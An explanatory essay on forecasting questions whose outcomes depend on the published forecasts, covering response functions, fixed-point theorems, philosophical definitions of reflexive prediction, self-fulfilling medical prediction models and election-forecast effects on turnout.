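# Forecasting questions whose answers depend on the forecasts made about them

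## When a forecasting question depends on its own forecasts

Most forecasts do not affect the events they predict. A forecast of rain, for example, does not change the weather. But some events do respond to forecasts. Suppose a newspaper prints, every morning, the probability that a certain bank will suffer a run, in which so many depositors withdraw their money at once that the bank cannot pay them all. If the printed figure jumps from 10% to 60%, some depositors who see it will withdraw their money to be safe, which makes a run more likely. The correct probability therefore depends on which probability the newspaper prints.

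A *reflexive question* is one whose answer depends in part on the forecasts, prices or bets that people make about it. Sociologists have written about such cases as self-fulfilling prophecies since the 1940s, and philosophers of science took them up as reflexive predictions in the 1960s. Machine-learning researchers have studied them since 2020 as *performative prediction*, meaning prediction that changes the data or outcomes used to judge it.

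### Questions, prices and scores

A question's *resolution* is its official answer (yes, no or a value), decided by criteria written in advance. For example, a question about a bank run might resolve yes if the regulator reports before 31 December that the bank has suspended withdrawals, and no otherwise. A probability forecast gives the chance of a yes as a number between 0 and 1 (or 0% and 100%).

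The number can come from one expert, from the median of many people's entries on a forecasting site, or from a prediction market, where people trade contracts on the outcome. Suppose a contract pays $1 if the bank suffers a run and nothing otherwise, and it trades at 30 cents. A trader who puts the chance of a run at 40% expects to gain 10 cents per contract by buying, which pushes the price up. A trader who puts the chance at 20% expects to gain the same amount by selling, which pushes it down. The price ends up somewhere among the traders' beliefs, so people read 30 cents as a 30% chance. This reading is approximate because fees, thin trading and traders' appetite for risk also affect the price.

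A scoring rule grades a forecast against the outcome. The Brier score is the squared difference between the two, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, so lower is better. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of a run is 70%. Reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Reporting 90% gives 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25, and reporting 50% also gives 0.25. In general, a forecaster who believes the probability is q and reports p expects a score of q(1 − q) + (p − q)², which is smallest when p = q. A *proper scoring rule* is one under which honest reporting gives the best expected score.

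The algebra works only if q is fixed while the forecaster chooses p. In the newspaper's case, q changes with p, and whether honesty is still the best strategy is a separate and harder question.

### The response function

The *response function* f describes how the event depends on the forecast: f(p) is the actual probability of the event once the newspaper has printed the forecast p. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, use a bank run as their example too, with the function

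f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

With this f, printing 30% makes the probability of a run just under 25%, and printing 80% makes it about 82%. Even printing 0% leaves a probability of about 8%, as it would if depositors had other reasons to worry. Three forecasts (10%, 60% and 90%) are still accurate after printing. Each is a *fixed point*, a forecast with f(p) = p. The function is invented for illustration.

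The value f(p) already averages over everything else the forecaster does not know, such as whether the central bank will step in. It also adds up the reactions of different audiences. In *Price as Focal Point*, a paper on prediction markets from a private firm's research department, Nechepurenko (2026) writes the total response to a market price as a weighted sum over political elites, the media, voters and traders, each with their own sensitivity to the price. One audience may make the event more likely while another makes it less likely, and f then shows only the net effect.

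The influence is *self-fulfilling* where f rises with p, meaning that a higher forecast makes the event more likely, and *self-defeating* where f falls. The bank-run function rises almost everywhere, with a slight dip for forecasts below 1%. The standard example of self-defeating influence is a wheat glut, which the philosopher Roger Buck described in 1963 and Harel (2026) discusses in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*. An economist forecasts an oversupply of wheat, growers believe it and switch their land to other uses, and the oversupply does not occur. If the response function were f(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p, publishing a 20% chance of a glut would lead to an actual chance of 68%, and publishing 80% would lead to 32%.

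Raising the forecast can make an event more likely over one range of probabilities and less likely over another. For example, depositors may panic if the forecast probability of a bank run is 50%, but calm down if it is 95%, because a forecast that high would already have led the government to guarantee their money.

### Four routes from forecast to event

Readers may react to the forecast, as the depositors do. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes a navigation system that sends people leaving a concert down a small country road because an accident has partly blocked the main one. So many drivers follow the advice that the small road jams and is no longer the fastest route. They falsify the prediction without meaning to, while trying to get home.

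A decision-maker may act on the forecast. Some American school districts predict each student's chance of graduating and give extra help to those with low predictions, so a low forecast raises the chance of graduation. The district wants the forecast to be self-defeating. When a lender charges higher interest to borrowers with a high predicted risk of default, the forecast is self-fulfilling, because the higher payments make default more likely. Both cases come from Kehrenberg and colleagues. An outsider has a better chance of working out the response function in these cases than with a crowd of depositors, because only one institution responds to the forecast, often under a written policy.

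Someone with a stake may change the event being forecast. An employee who holds contracts that pay if a product launch slips past June has a reason to delay the launch, whatever probability the market shows. Harel imagines a case where the stake is a price rather than a bet. A ministry economist sets the price of wheat by predicting supply and demand. The growers want a higher price, so they deliberately grow less than the economist predicted and accept a poor season, hoping the shortage will discredit the economist. Harel suspects that firms under real price controls sometimes do this, but has no documented case and points out that firms would conceal it.

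Finally, the resolution criteria may refer to forecasts. For example, the forecasts determine the answer to "Will the median forecast on this question be above 60% on 1 June?" without any depositor or saboteur having to act. In an odder example from Harel, a scholar predicts how many papers will appear in a certain group of open journals. The prediction would have been one too high, but the scholar publishes it as a paper in one of those journals, so it counts towards the total and comes true.

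### Which forecasts count as reflexive

Philosophers have argued on and off since the 1960s about which of these cases belong together. Much of the argument was about when a successful prediction is evidence for the theory behind it. Their hard cases are also useful for forecasting questions, though the best answer to a case is not always the same in both settings.

The starting point was *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948), which again uses a bank run as its parable. In 1932 the Last National Bank is solvent, but a rumour spreads that it is not, depositors queue for their money, and the bank fails. Merton defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as one that begins as "a false definition of the situation" and evokes behaviour that makes it true. He mentions the "suicidal prophecy", which prevents its own fulfilment, only in a footnote. Requiring the prophecy to be false at first fits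 badly with probabilities. A forecast of 30% is neither true nor false when it is made, and a newspaper that turns a likely run into a certain one has influenced it even if the run would have happened anyway. A defender can reply that Merton needed the requirement because he was explaining how false beliefs come to look well founded. Most of the essay is about racial prejudice. White trade unionists shut Black workers out of unions as strikebreakers, the exclusion left many of those workers with little other than strikebreaking, and the unionists took the result as proof that they had been right. A definition for forecasting questions does not need to begin with a false belief.

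**Must anyone publish the forecast?** Buck's definition of 1963, which Harel quotes, had four conditions:

1. The prediction would have had a different truth value if its publicity had been different.
2. Its actual publicity was necessary for people to hold the beliefs that moved them.
3. People believed the prediction and acted on it, or would have done so had they heard it.
4. Something about the publicity or its effects was abnormal, or at least unexpected.

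Under this wording, an unpublished forecast can be reflexive. An analyst's prediction of a bank run, for example, is reflexive even if the analyst tells nobody, as long as publishing it would have started a run.

The last condition seems to exclude forecasts that are meant to influence the outcome, such as the school district's graduation forecasts, which everyone there expects to change who graduates. Grünbaum (1963), in *Comments on Professor Roger Buck's Paper "Reflexive Predictions"*, was more favorable and praised the contrast between normal and abnormal conditions as a sound way to mark off reflexive predictions in the social sciences. Buck could answer the objection by saying that one surprised onlooker is enough, because the condition allows the surprise to belong to whoever learns of the effect, but then whether a forecast is reflexive depends on who that is.

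Romanos's (1973) definition of a reflexive prediction leaves out beliefs and requires only that the way someone formulates and spreads the prediction be a causal factor in its coming true or false. Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, revised this by treating a prediction as an abstract claim that can reach people in many ways. For example, placing a new pupil in a reading group for poor performers conveys a prediction to anyone who knows what the group is for. By that standard, a regulator who sends extra inspectors to one bank conveys a prediction about that bank to observant depositors, even without publishing a number.

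**Must the outcome change?** Kopec reads Romanos as requiring that the spread of a prediction be sufficient, in the circumstances, to bring about the event. This condition is too broad because it can include a bank failure that the publicity was sufficient to cause but that would have happened anyway, so the forecast made no difference. It is also too narrow because it excludes forecasts that make an outcome much more likely without guaranteeing it. In one example, Smith leads Jones by nine votes among people who have decided, and ten undecided voters will each toss a coin. If an analyst announces on television that Jones will win, 18 people who had not planned to vote will turn out for Jones. The announcement raises Jones's chance of winning from about 0.1% to about 99.9%, but it is not strictly sufficient to change the result, since all ten coins could still fall for Smith.

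Kopec therefore calls a prediction *strongly reflexive* if spreading it is enough to change whether it is true, and *weakly reflexive* if spreading it changes the probability of the event at all. If a newspaper's forecast of a bank run raises the chance of a run from 10% to 15%, the forecast is weakly reflexive even if the bank survives.

Kopec argues that a shift with no visible result matters even to someone who cares only about which predictions came true, because it changes how strongly a successful prediction supports the hypothesis behind it. Suppose three voters each toss a coin to choose between candidates X and Y, and an analyst predicts that X will win on the hypothesis that voter A will choose X. If the analyst tells nobody, X is three times as likely to win if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. If announcing the prediction makes voter B certain to choose X, that ratio falls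 to two. Other reactions can raise it to four or lower it to three quarters, in which case a correct prediction is evidence against the hypothesis that produced it. Anyone who judges forecasters by their record on reflexive questions faces the same difficulty.

Kopec compares spreading a prediction with withholding it, whereas a response function shows how the chance of the event varies with the number published. Suppose any published forecast about a bank frightens its depositors, whatever the number, so the chance of a run is 5% with no forecast and 20% with one. The forecast is weakly reflexive, but f is flat, so the newspaper can print 20% and be right.

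Lowe (2018) argues in *The Significance of Self-Fulfilling Science* that even probability is the wrong measure of a prediction's influence. In 1981, Marwell and Ames tested a strong version of the economists' free-rider hypothesis, that people will contribute nothing to a shared good. Most groups gave between 40% and 60% of their resources, but economics graduate students gave about 20%. Researchers still dispute whether economics makes people selfish or selfish people choose economics. Lowe imagines telling some participants the prediction of zero and finding that they give 20% while the others give 50%. The prediction is still false, and its chance of coming exactly true has hardly changed, even though behaviour has moved much closer to it. Questions that resolve as a number can avoid this problem fairly easily if the response function gives the expected value. The function then captures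 the full influence of publishing zero, which lowers the expected contribution of those who hear it from 50% to 20%.

Merton thought that even a private belief could be self-fulfilling, and gave the example of a student who is sure of failing an examination, worries when they should be studying, and fails. Harel goes further and uses belief instead of publication as the criterion, because a prediction can be public and still have no effect if nobody believes it. In Harel's definition, a theory is self-defeating relative to a group of people if an earlier prediction from it was true, a later prediction of the same quantity was false, the group believed the later prediction, and their reaction to that belief was enough to make that prediction false. Swapping "true" and "false" gives the definition of a self-fulfilling theory.

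This excludes the scholar whose paper counts towards its own total, and also another of Harel's cases, in which a scientist predicts the number of newspaper reports about scientific articles. Editors report the prediction because readers may like it, without judging whether it is right, and their reports bring the total up to the predicted number. Harel thinks that defenders of the Romanos definition should be uneasy about counting such cases. They can answer that the prediction came true because of how it spread, which is what they set out to define. For forecasting questions their answer seems right, since the forecaster's score doesn't depend on what the editors believed. Harel considers the rival definitions inadequate for studying how belief in a theory affects its predictive success, but does not call them wrong.

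The belief-based definition is also hard to apply to forecasting questions. It requires an earlier prediction of the same quantity, so that a scientist can look for a change without guessing what would otherwise have happened, but many forecasting questions are one-offs. And growers who set out to falsify a forecast can hardly believe that it will come true. Harel could say they believe it describes what would happen if they did nothing, but then the scientist would have to guess at that unobserved outcome, which the definition was supposed to avoid.

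Suppose the student goes on a forecasting site, gives a 20% chance of passing, despairs and fails. If the despair caused both the forecast and the failure, the forecast did not affect the result, so it does not make the question reflexive. If the student also bets on failing, the bet gives the student a reason to fail, and the question is reflexive even if nobody else sees the bet.

*Some Comments on the Problem of Self-Affecting Predictions* (Rochberg, 1967), written at the RAND Corporation, gives an older and less discussed definition that handles this well. It counts a prediction as public if at least one person who might affect its accuracy knows of it. There must also be a plausible causal chain by which such people could significantly affect the event, which rules out changing a vote or two in a national election. The definition deliberately includes predictions that might affect themselves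 but do not. This makes it too loose for testing theories, but it is probably the most useful of these definitions for writing questions, because the writer has to decide in advance, when nobody can compare the world with the forecast to the world without it.

A case from 2024 meets Rochberg's definition but may not meet Kopec's. On Polymarket, a large prediction market, the price for Joe Biden's withdrawal from the presidential race reportedly rose from about 19% before the debate of 27 June to 33% during it and roughly 50% by the next day. Donors and party officials could see the price and act on it, so Rochberg's conditions hold. It is much harder to tell whether the price changed the probability of withdrawal, as Kopec would require, because the debate was influencing everyone at the same time. Nechepurenko, who reports the figures, does not claim that the market caused the panic.

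**Must people be involved?** Merton held that the phenomenon occurs only in human affairs, since predicting the return of Halley's comet does not change its orbit. Grünbaum replied in 1956 with the example of a guided missile. A computer predicts that the missile will miss and sends it new instructions, and the missile then hits. Buck objected that a missile follows orders and has no beliefs, and Grünbaum answered that he had meant the example as an objection to Merton's account, not Buck's. Harel fairly concludes that each had settled the matter by his choice of definition. If we define the phenomenon with a response function, there is little left to dispute, and the missile qualifies because its chance of hitting depends on the forecast.

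### Two uses of "self-fulfilling"

Some papers use "self-fulfilling" in another sense. Oesterheld and colleagues apply it to every fixed point, that is, to any forecast that is still accurate after publication. In what follows, it means only that a higher forecast makes the event more likely. The wheat function f(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p has a fixed point at 50%, so a forecast of 50% is self-fulfilling in their sense, even though raising the forecast makes a glut less likely. In their bank-run example, a published forecast of 30% is not a fixed point, because the actual chance is below 25%, but a higher forecast would still lead more depositors to withdraw their money.

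## Whether an accurate forecast exists, and what happens when there are several

A newspaper that wants to print an accurate chance of a bank run needs a fixed point, a number that is still right after depositors have read it. Two papers published in 1954 showed that, under fairly mild conditions, at least one such number always exists. The economist Oskar Morgenstern had argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible, because a public forecast can provoke the behaviour that makes it wrong.

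### The argument from continuity

In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), Grunberg and Modigliani considered the price of a commodity, which depends on the price suppliers expect and therefore on any forecast they believe. In *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions* (1954), Herbert Simon considered elections, where a forecast may draw some voters to the predicted winner and others to the predicted loser.

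Suppose a candidate will get 55% of the vote if the published forecast is 50%, and a bandwagon effect adds a fifth of a point to the result for each extra point in the forecast. A pollster who publishes 55% will be wrong, because the candidate will get 56%. If the forecast is x, the result is f(x) = 0.45 + 0.2x, so the forecast that comes true is 56.25%. If voters prefer underdogs, so that each extra point in the forecast lowers the result by a fifth of a point, the accurate forecast is about 54.2%. In both cases the pollster can allow for the reaction in advance.

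For yes/no questions, an accurate forecast exists whenever f is continuous, meaning that its graph has no jumps. To prove this, let g(p) = f(p) − p, the gap between the actual probability and the published one. Since f(0) and f(1) are probabilities, g(0) = f(0) is at least 0 and g(1) = f(1) − 1 is at most 0. Since f is continuous, g is too. It starts at or above zero and ends at or below zero, so by the intermediate value theorem it must equal zero at some p from 0 to 1. At that point f(p) = p, so the forecast p is accurate.

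With three or more outcomes, a forecast is a list of probabilities that add up to 1, and "above" and "below" no longer have a clear meaning. Both 1954 papers therefore used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which states that every continuous function from a closed, bounded and convex set to itself maps at least one point to itself. The possible forecasts over n outcomes form such a set (for three outcomes, a triangle), so if the actual probabilities respond continuously to the forecast, at least one forecast matches the probabilities it produces.

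Boundedness matters as well as continuity. If sellers always charge a dollar more than the forecast price, no forecast is accurate. Probabilities and vote shares are always bounded, but for a price we need some reason to think it cannot rise without limit.

The theorem relies on an assumption about how people react to forecasts, so mathematics alone cannot prove that an accurate forecast exists. Vote shares, for example, cannot vary continuously, because votes come in whole numbers. If 100 voters split evenly and one more voter always votes against the predicted winner, nobody can publicly name the winner and be right. But a probability can vary continuously even when the event cannot. If the last voter is only more likely to oppose a candidate with a higher forecast, an accurate probability may well exist.

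Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that social prediction is difficult mainly for the same reasons as private prediction, where nobody hears the forecast. This seems too optimistic. Palacio-Vera points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (2023) that forecasters need to know the whole response function to find the fixed point, including how far the public will believe them. If only half of the bandwagon voters believe the pollster, the accurate forecast drops from 56.25% to about 55.6%. A pollster who assumed that all of them would believe the forecast would make only a small error, because the reaction is weak, but stronger reactions require much more precise knowledge.

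### When the response jumps

Suppose health officials will act against a disease if the published chance of an outbreak exceeds 50%, and that an outbreak happens if and only if they don't act. A forecast of 50% or less then guarantees an outbreak (f(p) = 1), and a higher forecast guarantees that there won't be one (f(p) = 0), so no forecast is accurate. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, use almost exactly this example, with Covid-19 and social distancing, and note that it is sometimes called the prophet's dilemma. They avoid the problem by forecasting the chance of an outbreak with action and the chance without it, instead of a single overall chance.

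The proof fails here because f jumps over the line f(p) = p without touching it. Only a downward jump can do this. If f never falls, it has a fixed point no matter how many jumps it has (a special case of Tarski's fixed-point theorem), so an accurate forecast always exists when the influence is purely self-fulfilling.

Downward jumps seem plausible wherever an institution follows a written cut-off. For example, Perdomo (2025) notes in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that schools giving extra help to students with low graduation forecasts often use a fixed threshold. A market price can trigger intervention in the same way. Crowds, such as a bank's depositors, are more likely to respond smoothly, because different people become alarmed at different numbers. But smooth individual responses do not always guarantee that an accurate forecast exists. Jordan (1980)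 found in *On the predictability of economic events* that even in otherwise well-behaved model economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster relies on a very narrow class of data.

Uncertainty about the cut-off can make f continuous again. Suppose the chance that officials act rises steadily from 0 at a forecast of 45% to 1 at a forecast of 55%. Between those values f(p) = 10(0.55 − p), and a forecast of 50% is now accurate because officials act half the time.

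The slope of f there is −10, so small errors have large effects. If the newspaper prints 51%, the chance of an outbreak is 40%. If the forecaster has misjudged the officials slightly, and the range in which they waver is 47% to 57%, then printing 50% leads to a 70% chance of an outbreak. Pandemic modellers face a version of this problem. *Performative paternalism* notes that the public may respond to worsening conditions with more social distancing than the modellers anticipated.

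The forecaster also can't find 50% by replacing each forecast with the actual chance it produced. If the first forecast is 50.1%, the actual chance is 49%. Publishing 49% makes the chance 60%, publishing 60% makes it 0%, and publishing 0% makes it 100%. The forecasts then alternate between 0% and 100% for ever. Smaller corrections would work. A forecaster who starts at 51% and moves only a tenth of the way towards the actual chance each time goes to 49.9% and then to 50.01%.

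Randomising is another solution, even when f jumps. In the original example, with a sharp cut-off at 50%, suppose the newspaper tosses a coin each week to decide whether to print 50% or 50.1%. When it prints 50%, officials do nothing and there is an outbreak; when it prints 50.1%, they act and there is none. Over many weeks, the average forecast and the outbreak rate are both about 50%. If readers treat 50% and 50.1% as the same forecast, the forecasts are *calibrated*, meaning that events occur about as often as forecast. A reader who looked at the decimal, however, could tell each week whether there would be an outbreak.

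Perdomo proves a general result of this kind for any forecasting method that stays calibrated against an opponent who chooses outcomes after seeing each forecast. A forecaster can run the method for n rounds, pick at random one of the n prediction rules it used, and get nearly calibrated forecasts without knowing the response function. The error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, even if f is discontinuous. One such method adds up past errors, giving more weight to those from similar forecasts, and chooses a forecast that makes the weighted sum zero. This answers much of the complaint that the 1954 papers require forecasters to know too much, but only where similar cases recur, as with students or patients, rather than in a single election, where it helps little.

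The resulting forecasts can also be poor. In Perdomo's example, the actual chance is one percentage point above any forecast up to 50% and one point below any higher forecast. Randomising around 50% is calibrated but gives a Brier score of about 0.25, the worst that any fixed forecast could get. Forecasting 0% is slightly inaccurate, because the actual chance is then 1%, but its expected score is 0.01.

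### Sentences about their own probability

The outbreak problem also arises in logic, without any officials. The sentence "The probability assigned to this sentence is below 50%" is true if it is assigned 40% and false if it is assigned 60%.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) describes a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them day by day. It treats the probabilities as prices in an imaginary market. The procedure is a *logical inductor*, meaning that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only limited losses. Each trader's orders must vary continuously with the prices, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem the procedure can always find prices at which the traders gain almost nothing.

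Garrabrant and colleagues considered, for each day, the sentence "Today's price for this sentence is below 50%," and proved that the price converges to 50%. Each day's sentence is true if its price is below 50% and false otherwise. But the price gets so close to 50% that no trader can exploit which side it falls on, because traders' orders must vary continuously with the price. Perdomo's randomised forecasts pass their tests for much the same reason, since his guarantee covers only tests that vary continuously with the forecast.

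*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) instead changes what happens at the threshold. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions such as "Does this program output 1 with probability above 50%?", even when the program consults the oracle. A program could query the oracle about itself and then do the opposite of what the oracle predicts. The oracle must answer correctly when the probability is above or below 50%, but it may answer at random when the probability is exactly 50%. If it answers yes to this program half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, so the probability is exactly 50% and the random answer is allowed.

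For the outbreak, this would mean officials tossing a coin whenever the forecast was exactly 50%, which would make 50% accurate. A forecaster usually can't arrange that. The logical results show that probabilities can stay coherent despite self-reference, but they don't give a newspaper a reliable forecast to print when officials follow a sharp rule.

A program that asks the oracle about itself and then does what the oracle predicts has the opposite problem, because more than one answer is accurate. The oracle will be right whether it always says yes, always says no, or says yes half the time.

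### Three accurate forecasts of one bank run

The bank-run function from Oesterheld and colleagues, f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9), has the same feature, since forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all accurate. The facts about the bank and its depositors are the same in each case, and they do not determine which forecast is correct until the newspaper has chosen one.

Several accurate forecasts can exist only if the influence is self-fulfilling and fairly strong. Between two accurate forecasts, the actual probability rises by as much as the forecast does, so the average slope of f is 1. If the absolute value of the slope never exceeds some constant below 1, Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees exactly one accurate forecast. If the influence is purely self-defeating, there is never more than one, however steep f is.

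Suppose the newspaper repeatedly replaces its forecast with the probability that the last forecast produced. Near a fixed point, each revision multiplies the forecast's distance from that point by roughly the slope there. The slope is 0.4 at 10%, 1.225 at 60% and 0.64 at 90%, so forecasts near 10% or 90% move towards those values, while forecasts near 60% move away from it.

| Revisions | Starting from 50% | Starting from 70% |
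|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 70.0% |
| 1 | 47.6% | 71.8% |
| 2 | 44.6% | 73.8% |
| 5 | 31.7% | 80.3% |
| 10 | 11.6% | 88.0% |

A 20-point difference in the first forecast thus grows to about 76 points, though nothing else about the bank has changed. Smaller corrections, which helped with the outbreak, only slow the movement away from 60% here, because the actual probability is always further from 60% than the forecast is.

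The model assumes that the bank's depositors respond the same way each time and that the bank survives long enough for ten revisions. A forecaster who knows f could also skip the revisions and print 60% straight away. Stability matters more where forecasters learn from results, for instance when a company retrains a prediction model every year on data that the previous year's model influenced.

Palacio-Vera models a crowd whose members revise their expectations after each error. He calls people "hermits" if they do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a busy road, and "trackers" if they do the same, like depositors in a bank run. With enough hermits, the crowd settles at a stable equilibrium. An accurate public forecast is then possible whenever an accurate private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how many people will believe it. With only trackers,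 a forecast that everyone believes can come true even if no accurate private forecast was possible, because the forecast coordinates the crowd. The outbreak forecast is unstable, unlike the forecast for a crowd with enough hermits, because the outbreak depends on one group of officials with a narrow range of indecision, whereas Palacio-Vera's crowds contain many people who each have a negligible effect.

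### Whether accuracy excuses the result

Either 10% or 90% would be an accurate forecast if the newspaper printed it, but printing 10% would make a run on the bank much less likely. So if the newspaper prints 90% and the bank fails, the editor can say that the forecast was accurate, but that is a weak defence. Since both forecasts would be accurate, the editor has to choose between them on some other basis, such as judgement, habit, a scoring rule or last week's number. This is true even if the editor thinks that choosing a forecast by its consequences is manipulation and not a forecaster's job.

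The defence is stronger when there is only one accurate forecast. In the outbreak example with wavering officials, the accurate forecast of 50% leaves an even chance of an outbreak, while a false forecast of 60% would prevent one. A forecaster who published 60% for that reason might do good once, but officials who noticed would have reason to discount later forecasts.

Mistakes are also harder to notice when a forecast makes itself accurate. King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, imagine police captains who receive predictions of crime hotspots that are random because of a software bug. One captain sends extra officers to the predicted hotspots, where they record more crime, so the predictions appear to be right. Another only rotates which officers patrol the hotspots, sees that the predictions fail, and has a reason to investigate. A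 third sends officers away from the hotspots, so less crime is recorded there, and this captain also learns that something is wrong. King and Mertens call the first captain's situation "errors without error signals". The amount of crime may not have changed, only the amount that police recorded, but a forecasting question would often be resolved using the recorded amount.

With the bank-run function, the actual probability is within about 8 percentage points of whatever number the newspaper prints. A newspaper that chose its forecasts for many such banks at random would therefore look fairly well calibrated.

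King and Mertens attribute most such cases to people wrongly treating something as independent of their own actions. But the signal can be missing even when everyone understands the influence. Doctors who predict a poor outcome for a patient in a coma may withdraw life support, and the patient then dies. The doctors may have good reasons for this, but the death cannot show whether the prognosis was right.

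The most precise version of this argument concerns medical prediction models. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients. It decides to treat those a model predicts will live longest, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withdraws treatment from the patients who would have benefited.

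A hypothetical example shows why the centre might not notice. Suppose half the patients have each kind of tumour, and the centre used to treat everyone. Six-month survival is 70% for slow tumours with or without treatment. For fast tumours it is 40% with treatment and 20% without. A model fitted to the old records correctly predicts 70% and 40%, and the centre now treats only patients with a prediction above 50%. Survival with fast tumours falls to 20%. A common measure of a model's performance is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. This measure rises from about 0.65 to 0.75 because the two groups' survival rates now differ more.

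Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if this ranking measure does not fall after deployment. This condition is weaker than accuracy after publication. The model still predicts 40% survival for patients of whom only 20% survive, so a calibration check would reveal the problem. They also prove that, in their setting, a model calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions, because it has either left treatment unchanged or changed it only for patients on whom treatment has no effect. A model that helps patients can lose accuracy because it helps them, and a hospital might withdraw it for that reason.

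The theorems cover a simple case with one yes/no patient characteristic, a fixed cut-off, and a previous policy of treating everyone or no one. In simulations, some models that ranked patients well were harmful even when treatment effects were not extreme. This shows that the problem can occur under ordinary conditions, but not how often it occurs in hospitals.

Retraining can turn the cancer centre's model into one that is both harmful and accurate. A model fitted to the new records predicts 20% survival for patients with fast tumours, the centre withholds treatment, and 20% survive. Suppose the centre later lowers its cut-off to 30%. The retrained model's prediction of 20% would still come true, because the centre would withhold treatment, but a prediction of 40% would also come true, because it would lead to treatment. Both predictions are fixed points, but 20 more of every hundred patients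 with fast tumours would survive six months under the higher one. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a similar risk with ECMO, a treatment in which a machine takes over the work of the lungs. If a model leads doctors to deny ECMO to stem-cell transplant patients because their predicted survival is below 10%, improvements in the treatment that would have changed the prediction may go unnoticed.

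Outside experts quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study suggesting potential patient harms* mostly supported the study's conclusions. One of them, Ian Simpson of the University of Edinburgh, said AI models of this type were not yet widely used in Britain's National Health Service.

*Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026), however, restates a result that decisions based on calibrated predictions are, on average, no worse than treating everyone or treating no one, though they may harm subgroups. This does not show that predictions would help the cancer centre's patients, because net benefit, the standard measure behind such results, goes up when people who go on to have the predicted event are treated, whether or not the treatment helps them. *2-Step Agent* (2026) gives an example where even a perfectly calibrated prediction leads a rational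 decision-maker to withhold a beneficial treatment. The decision-maker does not know how much treatment past patients received, and so underestimates the treatment's effect. Disclosing that figure corrects the decision.

Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), responding to a different article, argue in *Precision psychiatry* that it is an overstatement to call prediction models futile or harmful unless they capture causes. A model can identify people at high risk, and clinicians can offer them extra help that is known to work on average. In one of their examples, a high score on a tool that predicts violence by people with severe mental illness might lead to more frequent appointments or treatment for substance misuse. They agree that choosing between treatments requires causal methods.

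The two positions are mostly compatible, because the danger depends largely on who gets the help. Predictions of bad outcomes tend to fail when the people they concern get more help, as intended, and to come true when those people get less. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore recommend a trial that gives the model to randomly chosen caregivers and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. Where hospitals already use a model, *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and looking for patients whom doctors treated despite a poor prognosis.

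## How much published forecasts change what happens

A bank run can have three accurate forecasts only if the chance of a run responds strongly to the printed forecast. The response functions above are invented, and real ones are hard to measure because a newspaper prints only one forecast on a given morning. If it prints 60% and the bank fails, nobody learns what would have happened if it had printed 10%.

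Comparing many banks reveals little about how much a published forecast changes a bank's chance of failing. Suppose a newspaper makes good forecasts for a thousand banks whose depositors never read it. Banks with a forecast of 60% will fail six times as often as banks with a forecast of 10%, so a graph of failure rates against forecasts will be a line with a slope of 1. Yet every bank's response function is flat, meaning its chance of failing would be the same whatever the newspaper published. The forecasts match the failure rates only because both depend on the banks' finances.

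The direct way to measure f is to publish randomly chosen forecasts. If the newspaper tossed a coin to decide whether to print 10% or 60% for each of many similar banks, the difference between the two groups' failure rates, divided by 0.5, would be the average slope of f between those forecasts. Adding a third group with no printed forecast would show the effect of publishing any forecast. Few editors would agree to this, since many of the numbers would be false. Researchers instead randomise what individuals see, or look for accidents that change a forecast but don't otherwise affect the event.

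Experiments on individuals miss part of a forecast's effect. If a forecast leads donors to stop giving and the campaign then cancels its advertising, the cancellation affects both voters who saw the forecast and those who did not, so comparing the two groups will not detect it.

### Election forecasts and turnout

The best-known evidence that probability forecasts keep people from voting comes from *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020). The researchers recruited 1,171 people for a five-round voting game. Each player started with $15 and joined one of two teams. Voting cost $1 and raised the team's chance of winning, and each player gained $2 if the team won and lost $2 if it lost. Before deciding whether to vote, players saw a chance of victory and a vote share, both set at random.

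Players voted less often as the stated chance moved away from 50%. Compared with a stated chance of 50%, a chance of 70% lowered voting by 3.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 5.1), and a chance of 90% lowered it by 6.9 points (3.6 to 10.2). Changes in the stated vote share had no detectable effect on voting.

Lower turnout can change who wins only if it reduces one side's vote by a larger proportion than the other's. Suppose a candidate is expected to get 52% of the vote, with a standard error of 2 points, which gives an 84% chance of winning. If 1% of this candidate's supporters stay home because of a forecast and nobody else does, the expected share falls to about 51.7% and the chance of winning to about 81%. If 1% of both candidates' supporters stay home, the chance remains 84%. In the game, Westwood and colleagues found no evidence that the effect differed between the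 leading and trailing sides.

Their suggestion that forecasts may have hurt Hillary Clinton in 2016 therefore depends on Democrats having reacted more than Republicans. As some support for this, they note that the websites that published probability forecasts had left-leaning audiences, and that more than 30% of Democrats in a national survey expected Clinton to win comfortably. But Democrats had other reasons to expect that, including ordinary polls.

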